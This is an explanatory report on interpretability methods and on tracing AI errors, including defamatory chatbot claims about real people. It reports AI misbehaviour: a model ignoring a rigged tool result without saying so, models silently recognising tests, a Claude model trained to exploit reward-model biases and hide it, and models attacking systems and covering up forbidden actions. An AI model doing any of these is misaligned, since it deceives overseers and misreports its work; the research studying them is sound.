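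Nothing in the original network determines the right value of λ, so the developers have to choose it, and their choice affects which features they find. Suppose an autoencoder can rebuild an activation in two ways. The first uses features with a total strength of 3 and leaves an error of 0.5, and the second uses a total strength of 8 and leaves an error of 0.1. If λ is 0.1, the loss (the error plus λ times the total strength) is 0.8 for the first way and 0.9 for the second, so training favours the first. If λ is 0.05, the losses are 0.65 and 0.5, so training favours the second.

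The features come without names, so a developer, or a language model working for the developer, reads the texts in which a feature is strongest and names it after what they seem to have in common. In a hiring tool, one feature might be strongest where applicants mention parental leave. The developer could then set that feature to zero for a few hundred applications and see whether the ratings change. Without such an experiment, the developer has only a guess about what the feature stands for, and no evidence that the feature affects anybody's rating.

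According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers had high hopes for autoencoders in 2023, when the method produced clear features in artificially simple models, but most of that hope was gone by 2025. Different teams got different lists of features from the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no visible connection to religion. When researchers used the features for practical tasks such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally did at least as well. Autoencoders can even find features with convincing names in networks with random parameters. They are still useful for suggesting what to test, but a developer who already suspects a factor should probably start with a probe.

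### Following features to an output

An attribution graph shows how features contributed to one output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, including how it distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones. To build one, the developers run the model on one input, note which features are active, and use gradients to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers later features and the output. They leave out weak connections because the full graph would be too large to read.

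*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a graph helped to explain a strange result. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492. Claude answered 491 and didn't mention the tool's different result. In the graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while Claude read the problem, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active at the tool's result. Both kinds of feature influenced the final answer, but the earlier features had more influence, so Claude had apparently worked out the answer before it used the tool.

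The answer was correct in this case, but the same behaviour could do harm elsewhere. Suppose a welfare agency's language model has to look up a claimant's benefit in an official table. If the model instead reports an amount it worked out itself, its reply will look normal, and the log will record that it consulted the table. A caseworker could notice the discrepancy by comparing the reported amount with the one in the table. The developers would need something like an attribution graph to find out where the wrong amount came from.

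The graph is an approximation. It relies on gradients, which describe the effects of small changes. Removing a feature is a large change, so developers should confirm an important connection by removing the feature and measuring the effect. The graph also omits whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Because each graph covers a single output, a hiring vendor that wants to know how its tool treats career breaks in general would have to make many graphs and check whether the same connections keep appearing.

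### Describing activations in ordinary language

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who mostly work at Anthropic, have developed a method whose results need no naming. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it in English. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training changes both models to reduce the average error:

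error = average of ‖h − R(D(h))‖²

D(h) is the description of activation h, and R turns a description back into an activation. The researchers report how good the result is as the share of variance explained:

share explained = 1 − error / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

An autoencoder that always returned the average activation, h̄, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so they failed to rebuild 20% to 40% of the variation. The missing part could include whatever decided an applicant's rating.

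The formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. Both models start as copies of the model under study, and the researchers first train them on summaries that another Claude model wrote. This training alone brings the share to between 0.3 and 0.4. In early experiments without it, some autoencoders produced garbled text even as their scores rose, so the two models could develop a private code. The researchers checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. The rebuilt activations got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

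The best example of the method's value is its use on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before Claude switched to it, and before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious hint. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", Claude still answered in Russian. They found the same pattern in conversations that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The descriptions suggested that Claude treated the user as a non-native English speaker.

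The descriptions therefore led the researchers to suspect a particular error in the training data, which they later found. Someone had translated prompts from other languages into English but left the responses in the original language. Claude had learned to look for faint signs of a user's "real" language and to answer in it. Few attempts to look inside a large model have traced a symptom to a confirmed cause in this way. The creators of a hiring tool could look for the training examples behind an unexplained preference by the same method, if the company that trained the model lets them search its data.

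Descriptions also contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a historical work that the text didn't mention. Statements are more often correct when they concern the general subject rather than names or quotations, and when they recur in the descriptions of neighbouring pieces of text. Deleting true statements from a description worsened the rebuilt activation more than deleting false ones did, but the difference was too erratic to serve as a test of single statements. All of these checks concern statements about the input, which people can compare with the text, but they can't check statements about what the model is planning or suspecting in the same way.

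Researchers can test such a statement indirectly by editing the description. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before Claude had written any of the next line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and adapted the related words. They then rebuilt an activation from each version of the description and added the difference between the two to Claude's own activation. Claude ended the next line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, and some of its lines made little sense. The description had therefore identified something that influenced the rhyme, though the edit didn't fully control it.

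The method could show what a model has inferred about a person it is assessing. The descriptions sometimes include a user's gender or occupation when the model could work it out from the context, so they might reveal that a hiring tool has guessed an anonymous applicant's gender. The vendor would then have to edit the activations to find out whether the guess affects the rating.

The descriptions also help creators judge how far to trust their own tests. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and don't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this in the descriptions at 50 random points in each of many conversations. They found such signs in 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and in more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 standard tests. In 7 of those 10 tests, Claude never wrote that it might be taking a test. Rewriting test questions to look more like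 real requests usually made the signs rarer. If a hiring tool behaves better when it recognises an audit, testing it on obviously artificial applications will make it look better than it is, which is another reason to test with real ones.

The computing power the method requires limits how widely anyone can use it. Training an autoencoder for the open model Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, not counting the preparatory training. Each activation then needs a description of about 500 word pieces, so describing every activation becomes impractical for conversations longer than about 10,000 word pieces. A job application is usually much shorter. Anthropic has published its code and several trained autoencoders for open models, so a vendor that uses one of those models can start with an existing autoencoder.

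The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic also introduced in 2026, takes much less computation to run. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, one for each pair of input and output numbers. The lens averages these tables over many texts to get one fixed formula per layer, which translates an activation into the words it makes more likely later on. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey present the J++ lens, a version that sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate table for each cluster and gives little or no weight to clusters that produce poor readings. In their tests, it revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. Both lenses only produce a list of words, so developers still have to work out how those words relate to the decision.

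### How readable are neurons?

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most of this machinery might be unnecessary. He wrote that researchers can study individual neurons directly, because superposition was the wrong explanation for the examples that had convinced the field, including him.

For one of these examples, the neuron for cats and cars, Cammarata looked at the pictures again and concluded that it responds to a V shape, which cats' faces and the fronts of some cars share. He also retrained the same image model with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% of those in the improved version were. He trained versions that differed in size by a factor of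 300, and even the small ones didn't combine unrelated things. A small version might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one had separate neurons for particular kinds.

Cammarata thinks that most neurons in language models that seem to have several unrelated meanings have one meaning that has branched into related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected a random mixture.

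Cammarata's best-known figure comes from a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and between 2% and 4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron, and each side can respond to different things. Cammarata warns that the figure depends on how many weak responses one counts and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, which could be counted as one job with offshoots or as three jobs.

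IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He objects that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose and that several of the essay's examples still look like mixtures.

The figures for an older model, GPT-2 XL, show how much the definition and the tools matter. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of its 307,200 neurons in 2023, and that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way and the model hasn't changed, so almost all of the rise must come from better tools and a different standard. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*,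 considers the essay an important contribution but points out that nobody has shown a like-for-like rise from 1.7% to 90%.

Nanda's other objection matters more to people who have to understand decisions. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture, because neurons act in combination. A hiring tool might have one neuron that clearly responds to gaps in employment and another that clearly responds to childcare. Its rating of an applicant would depend on how these two and thousands of others act together, so the vendor could label every neuron correctly and still not know whether the tool penalises parents.

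Cammarata, however, expects the work to get easier as it goes on, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what the neurons connected to it can be doing, much as in a crossword. On this view, understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the part someone cares about. He also suggests that studying neurons and their connections directly might be most of what the field needs, but he calls this highly speculative. In October, a more detailed technical paper was still to come.

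Other researchers are sceptical too. *Media Monitor* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Christopher Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the share of the best models' inner workings that anyone understands below 0.01%. His figure doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's 90%, which concerns whether single neurons have a recognisable subject rather than how a network works as a whole. The strong reading of the Montréal Declaration requires creators to know how a model gets from an application to a decision, so Hilton's measure is closer to what they need. Cammarata may still have made it easier to begin, because a developer can examine a neuron without first training an autoencoder.

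### Why the laboratories chose narrower questions

Two leading laboratories have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). The team now tries to solve specific problems that matter for the safe development of very capable AI, choosing those that best suit its skills, and measures its progress by experiment.

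Sparse autoencoders have had disappointing results, which helps explain why a team would want such measurements. Researchers had judged features largely by how well they reconstructed activations and how sensible their labels seemed, and they could improve both without getting better at detecting deception in a model's answers. A team that starts from a practical task can compare its method with a simple probe, or with just asking the model, and drop the method if it does no better.

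Anthropic's team followed a year later, for reasons more to do with urgency. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Developers look inside neural networks partly because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps. As models do more of their work in their internal activations, developers have to look there to catch problems. Claude and other systems have also damaged trust, for example by attacking other people's computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic has to find out what caused such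 incidents and explain it to the public. It also wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour.

Lindsey's team at Anthropic still does basic research on how models work, but at several levels of detail instead of always starting from the smallest parts. He published the update seven weeks after Cammarata's essay, and the two now favor different research strategies. If Cammarata is right that a network becomes easier to understand as researchers explain more of it, narrow investigations will miss much of that benefit.

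Most creators of decision systems have to act before this disagreement is settled. A hiring vendor, for example, needs to know whether its tool penalises career breaks before the next applicants arrive, and it can investigate that without mapping the whole network. It can find the direction in the network's activations that represents career breaks, move the activations to the midpoint along that direction, and compare the tool's ratings of real applications with and without the change.

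## Tracing false statements about a named person

A hiring vendor knows that its tool rates people, so it can collect the applications and compare the ratings. When a chatbot makes a false claim about someone, usually nobody set out to assess that person. A user asked a question and the model generated an answer. There is no score or cut-off to examine, and the company may learn of the answer only when the person complains. The model's creators then have to explain why it produced an answer instead of "I don't know", and why it made this particular claim.

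### Four people and companies who complained

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held public office or faced a criminal charge, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The story was false, but it correctly included his home town and the number and sex of his children. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb (2025) filed a complaint on his behalf in Norway under EU data protection law, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate.

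noyb searched newspaper archives and found nothing that could have inspired the story, according to Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*. OpenAI sent Holmen a standard reply. It told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that it had since improved with web search, and The Decoder reported that it did not address the specific allegations. In November 2026 noyb still listed the case as pending, with the Irish data protection authority now in charge.

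Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. The journalist had asked for a summary of a real lawsuit, which was newer than the model's data. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes the ruling of 19 May 2025 in OpenAI's favour. The journalist had worked out within 90 minutes that the claim was false, and OpenAI's expert called the company's efforts to prevent such errors industry-leading. The court did not have to find out why ChatGPT named Walters. He was a spokesman for the foundation, so ChatGPT may have used his name because it was plausible in a story about the foundation.

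Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, lost customers after Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. The company says that none of the pages Google cited contained the claim, and that one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract. Its managers tried Google's correction tools without success (Bensinger, *Si la IA difama a alguien, ¿quién es el responsable?*). In January 2026 a federal judge sent the company's libel suit against Google back to state court because Google had missed a deadline (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*, 2026).

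The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over 22 statements from August to October 2025, many of which accuse him of sexual assault. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Google replied that his claims mostly concerned hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) in its earlier chatbot Bard, and that it had dealt with them in 2023. The statements in the suit date from two years later. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, but did not decide whether his allegations are true.

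Starbuck's evidence includes the chatbot's own answers, which stated that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately engineered a bias against him. Adams would not rule out, at this early stage, that a chatbot can inspect its own design. But creators should not rely on these answers, because they come from the same process as its accusations against Starbuck. Google can check the number of users in its logs and search the chatbot's instructions and training records for a deliberate bias.

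### Working out what kind of error it is

Some false claims distort a real source. Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025) mentions that Minnesota's attorney general was suing several solar companies other than Wolf River, so Google's system may have wrongly added Wolf River to an account of those suits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) discusses suits over exaggeration. A court had found that Sergii Grybniak sold securities without registering them, but AI systems from Google and X allegedly stated that it had ruled he committed fraud, which it never did.

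Models also confuse people with others in the same story. ChatGPT once described a court reporter as the perpetrator of crimes he had written about, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. James Keene, who once worked undercover for the FBI, alleges that Google described him as serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina. The suspected serial killer he informed on is serving life there, so the system probably attributed that man's sentence to Keene. Keene says the false statements continued into September 2026, long after he had told Google about them (Bot Mutiny, *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google*, 2026).

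Developers can ask the same question many times to see whether the model repeats a claim. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2024 that when a model makes up an answer, the meaning tends to change from one run to the next. In Starbuck's list, the accusers change from day to day and include an ex-wife who does not exist, which suggests that the model made them up. But the claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 appears in four of the 22 statements. Meta's chatbot had already made that false claim, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), so both chatbots may have drawn on a common source. That source could even be news about his earlier suit against Meta. This is only a lead, because Starbuck chose which statements to include and his questions may have prompted some of them.

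### How a familiar name can lead to invention

Training on text teaches a model to guess. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat format, it continued with pickleball. It had no information about any Michael Batkin, but the name of a sport was the most likely kind of continuation. Developers later train models to say "I don't know" when they lack information, though OpenAI researchers argued in 2025 that standard tests work against this because they give no credit for that answer, so a model can score higher by guessing.

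When a user asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could not find him. In 2025, researchers examined this reply with attribution graphs and found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress that group. Claude answers "basketball" for Michael Jordan because his name activates these suppressing features, but it declines to answer for Batkin because his name does not.

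The researchers tested this account by changing the features:

- When they switched on the known-answer features for Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.
- When they weakened the same features for Jordan, Claude sometimes replied with words that suggested uncertainty.
- When they switched on the unknown-name features for Jordan, Claude still answered, which their account had not led them to expect.

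They also found the mechanism in an ordinary mistake. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Karpathy's name had activated some of the familiarity features, though more weakly than Jordan's, even though Claude did not have a correct answer. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

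The changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so the researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism. But there is independent evidence for it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for similar features in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1, using basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each feature they calculated a separation score:

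score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A feature that is active for 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. The best features worked for all four types of name. One responded to "Michael Joordan" but not to "Michael Jordan".

Ferrando and colleagues then asked the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline to answer almost every time, and removing that feature's direction from the parameters made it decline much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature could make it invent facts about a basketball player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The study also excluded names for which a model got some facts right, but too few for the name to count as known. These half-known names are the most likely to lead to false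 statements, and Karpathy's is the only one either team describes in detail.

Nobody has shown that this mechanism caused the story about Holmen. ChatGPT is a different model, and a private person's name should have left the default in place. Perhaps his surname was familiar, or the training data contained a little about his family, which would also explain the correct details. Even then, the mechanism would explain only why ChatGPT answered, not why the answer was about murder.

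### Searching the training data

Creators can try to explain the content of a claim by looking for training texts that made it more likely, starting with a search for the person's name. noyb's search of newspapers was no substitute for this, because only OpenAI can search all the data it used. But a name search misses texts that contributed without mentioning the person, such as reports of other family murders in Norway.

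Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted from statistics to machine learning in 2017, can in principle find those texts too. They estimate how the model would have changed if one training text had counted slightly more or less:

influence of z on s = ∇L(s)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here s is the false sentence and z is a training text. L, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives a text. Its gradient, ∇L, lists how fast L changes with each parameter. H, the Hessian, is a table of how the gradient of the average training loss changes with each parameter. A positive influence means that z made the sentence more probable. With N training texts, removing z lowers the logarithm of the sentence's probability by roughly the influence divided by N.

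Suppose a model has one parameter, with ∇L(s) = −3, ∇L(z) = −2 and H = 0.5. The influence is (−3) × (−2) / 0.5 = 12. If there are 1,000 training texts, removing z lowers the logarithm of the sentence's probability by 0.012, which reduces a probability of 10% to about 9.9%. One text rarely makes much difference unless the data contain few others like it.

For a model with a billion parameters, H has a billion billion entries, so developers have to approximate it. They also need a gradient for every training text they want to check. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters, partly by first selecting texts that shared words with the output. In the larger models, the most influential texts often shared an idea with the output rather than its wording. Influence was usually spread over many texts, so there may be no single document that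 caused a false statement.

The estimates are not very reliable for large networks. The formula assumes that training has continued until small changes cannot reduce the loss any further, but developers normally stop earlier. Juhan Bae and colleagues found in 2022 that the estimates often differ from what happens when someone removes a text and retrains the network from scratch. The estimates better predict how the finished network would change if its creators reduced the text's weight and adjusted the parameters slightly.

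In 2024, Tyler Chang and colleagues compared influence scores with an ordinary keyword search, using a model with 8 billion parameters. The keyword search was better at finding texts that stated a fact, while the influence method was better at finding texts that changed the model's answer. If a model invents a crime, there may be no text that states the claim, so a keyword search can find nothing. Creators can then treat texts with high influence scores as possible sources and test them by training a smaller model without them.

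Anthropic's researchers had a pattern across many conversations to follow when they traced Claude's unexpected replies in Russian to the training data. An investigator trying to trace a single false sentence about a person has much less evidence to work with.

### Remedies

| Remedy | What creators need to know | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the name | Which name to block | The model, and whatever it would have written |
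| Retrieve sources | Which pages concern the right person | The tendency to guess or misread |
| Edit the model | Which behaviour to change, and what else the edit affects | Related claims that the edit misses |
| Retrain without certain texts | Which texts caused the claim | The tendency to invent |

Filtering requires no understanding of the model. In a 2024 case about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking all information about him (noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it*). A filter on a name also affects other people with that name, and a user may get around it by describing the person instead of naming them. Filtering is still a sensible emergency measure because it can work within hours.

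Web search stopped ChatGPT from repeating the story about Holmen, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025). Search can also introduce errors. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over an AI Overview that allegedly called him a convicted sex offender. A First Nation cancelled his concert after reading it, and later apologised. Google said it improves its systems using cases in which the feature misinterprets web content (Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*). In May 2026 a Munich court held Google directly responsible for false AI Overviews about two publishers, as PPC Land reports. Google told journalists that it would appeal and that its summaries reflect what is on the web, according to Security Management. That defence is weak when the cited pages do not contain the claim, as Wolf River alleges.

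Editing changes selected parameters so that the model gives a different answer. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layer where a fact appeared to be stored was a poor guide to which layer to edit, so a successful edit does not prove that the creators know where the model stores the fact. They have to test the edit with other wordings, in other languages and on people with similar names. They could instead strengthen the model's tendency to decline to answer, but Ferrando and colleagues' method for doing this also made Gemma refuse a question about a well-known basketball player.

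noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune its model, meaning train it a little further, so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also argues that only full retraining could make him sure that the false data are gone. This would help if a training text contains the story. If ChatGPT made the story up, there is nothing to delete, and a model retrained on the same data could make it up again.

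### What creators can tell the person

Creators can often find the cause of a false statement if the answer drew on web pages. The log should list the pages the model received, and creators can rerun the question many times with and without a suspicious page. If the false claim appears only with that page, they can tell the person what the model misread and check whether it misreads similar pages about other people.

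When a model answers from its parameters alone, its creators can explain in general how familiarity with a name overrides the model's tendency to decline to answer. With enough work, they may also be able to show that this happened in a particular answer. They can only sometimes find out why the model produced one false claim rather than another.

Any such investigation needs the version of the model that produced the answer, along with its instructions, the full conversation and any pages it retrieved. A company that receives a complaint should save all of these before it changes anything. By the time noyb filed its complaint, OpenAI had replaced the model that generated the claim that Holmen was a murderer. Unless OpenAI kept a copy of that model, nobody can find out what happened inside it.

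## Testing whether the creators' understanding is correct

The engineers of a hiring tool may investigate it and become convinced that it rewards relevant experience and ignores career breaks. Their confidence is poor evidence that they are right, because a wrong account of a system can feel as complete as a correct one. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists used two popular tools to look for common problems in models, observing 11 of them and surveying 197. One tool builds additive models and graphs their terms, and the other produces SHAP charts. The data scientists misused the tools and trusted them too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The graphs of an additive model show its actual calculation, so people can misread even an accurate picture of a model.

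Kaur (2024) cites several studies in which practitioners and laypeople misjudged models despite having explanation tools. But in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), most of the ten practitioners were able to use such a tool to answer questions about a model, although they struggled with some of the concepts behind the tool. The study recommends good tutorials even for experienced practitioners.

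*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) describes interpretability as a match between how a person expects a system to behave and how it actually behaves. Creators can test for this match by predicting the system's decisions on new cases, predicting what a change will do, and looking for a fault that someone else has planted.

### Predicting decisions on new cases

For the simplest test, someone outside the team sets aside applications that the developers have never seen. The developers write down what the tool will decide on each one, and only then run it. Suppose the tool rejects 80% of applicants and a developer predicts 86% of its decisions correctly. That sounds good, but always guessing "reject" would be right 80% of the time. A fairer score is the share of the gap between this baseline and perfect prediction that she has closed:

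score = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline) = (0.86 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.30

She has closed only 30% of the gap. The following counts, invented for a test with 200 applications, would produce this score:

| | She predicted "reject" | She predicted "accept" |
|---|---|---|
| Tool rejected | 150 | 10 |
| Tool accepted | 18 | 22 |

She correctly predicted 150 of the 160 rejections but only 22 of the 40 acceptances, so she knows much less about what makes the tool accept an applicant than her accuracy suggests. The test is also too small to measure her score precisely. The 95% confidence interval for her score runs from about 3% to 57%. With 2,000 applications and the same percentages, it would narrow to about 21% to 39%.

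The score also depends on the baseline. If the rule "reject anyone with less than two years' experience" already predicts 84% of the decisions, the developer has closed only 2 of the remaining 16 points, or 12.5% of the gap. Reviewers should therefore compare her with the best simple rule they can find. Accounting for random variation in a language model's answers raises the score. If the tool gives its usual decision on an application only 97% of the time, nobody can expect to predict more than 97% of its decisions. The developer has then closed 6 of the 17 available points, or 35%, when compared with always guessing "reject".

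### Good predictions and missed errors

People can predict a model well and still overlook its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. The formula used either two variables, bathrooms and floor area, or eight. Some people could see its weights, and others saw only the prices it produced. All versions gave the same prices for typical apartments, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

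People who saw the weights of the two-variable version were the best at predicting its output, but they used that output no better than others did. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The exception was an experiment in which participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. In the last experiment, a warning that the apartment was unusual nearly eliminated the difference. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

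These participants were laypeople, and the model was a single price formula, so the result may not hold for developers. The researchers could see from the weights that the formula would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the unusual apartments. Readable weights therefore helped the researchers look for failures, even though they hindered participants who were handling one case after another. A good prediction test includes unusual cases and asks developers to predict each decision and judge whether it is sensible.

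### Predicting what a change will do

Developers can also predict decisions correctly for the wrong reason. Applicants with career breaks tend to have less experience, so a developer who thinks the tool penalises breaks will correctly predict many rejections even if the tool only counts years of work. A paired-change test can distinguish between the two explanations if the developer commits to a prediction first.

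Predictions about whether an edit to an application will change the decision need a different score when few decisions change. Suppose that removing the career break from 500 applications changes 20 decisions. Before the run, a developer names 25 applications whose decisions she expects to change, and 12 of them do. She is wrong about 21 applications, 13 that she named and 8 that she missed, so her accuracy is 95.8%. Guessing "no change" every time would be right 96% of the time, so a score that measures improvement over that guess puts her slightly below zero, even though she identified 12 of the 20 changes.

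Yet she found 12 altered decisions among the 25 applications she flagged, and 25 picked at random would have included only about one, so she clearly understands something about the tool. When an effect is rare, reviewers should therefore look at the share of altered decisions that were found (here 60%) and the share of warnings that were correct (here 48%).

### Finding a planted flaw

Predictions cover only the cases and changes that somebody thinks of. In a planted-flaw test, one group builds a fault into a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it.

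In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted flaws in models that classified X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In one case, they added a hospital's tag to the training X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that the model learned to treat the tag as a sign of age. In other models, the misleading cue was a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers counted a model as faulty only if adding the cue to other images switched more than 85% of them to the class paired with the cue in training.

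Attribution maps usually highlighted the tag in images that contained it, but they tended to do so even for sound models, which ignored the tag. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blur.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible misleading cues. The table gives the median ratings:

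| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When people weren't warned, none of the explanations led them to reject the faulty model. Attribution maps and concept scores helped somewhat by making people less enthusiastic about it, but someone who is undecided about a model can still use it. When people were warned, they rejected the faulty model only if they saw concept scores, which measure how much a concept matters to the output. Someone has to name the concept first, so this method can't find a cue that nobody suspects.

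All of these models classified images, and the results may differ for other data. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanation methods in another way and reaches the more optimistic conclusion that some of them may detect unknown cues.

The test must include sound models, because an investigator who calls every model faulty will catch every faulty one. A hiring vendor could ask an outside engineer to prepare ten copies of its tool and train five of them to mark down applicants for some irrelevant detail, such as a mention of night shifts. Investigators would have to identify the five and name the detail.

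### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic ran a harder test of this kind, a game in which teams searched a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku for a hidden objective. Anthropic had first trained the model on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases when it talked to users and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate into every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions. To win, teams had to discover the single objective behind these habits, which was to do whatever the model expected a reward model to score highly.

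According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes at this task depended crucially on access to the model's training data. In one earlier version, automated investigators succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. The first autoencoder may have served mainly as a complicated way to search those documents.

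Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game in 2026 with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English. The investigator was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the game. It won if its report established that the model knew its habits exploited documented biases of reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the win rates without training data, and the paper describes the other results:

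| Investigator's access | Result |
|---|---|
| No training data and no natural language autoencoder | Won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools |
| Natural language autoencoder, no training data | Won 12% to 15% of the time |
| Data from the first stage of training, including the invented documents | Searching the data worked well, and the autoencoder added nothing |
| All training data | Searching worked less well, and the autoencoder raised the win rate |

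More data made the search harder because the agent assumed that the fault came from later training and mostly looked there. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any of these settings. They revealed individual habits, such as the one involving chocolate, but not the objective that connected them.

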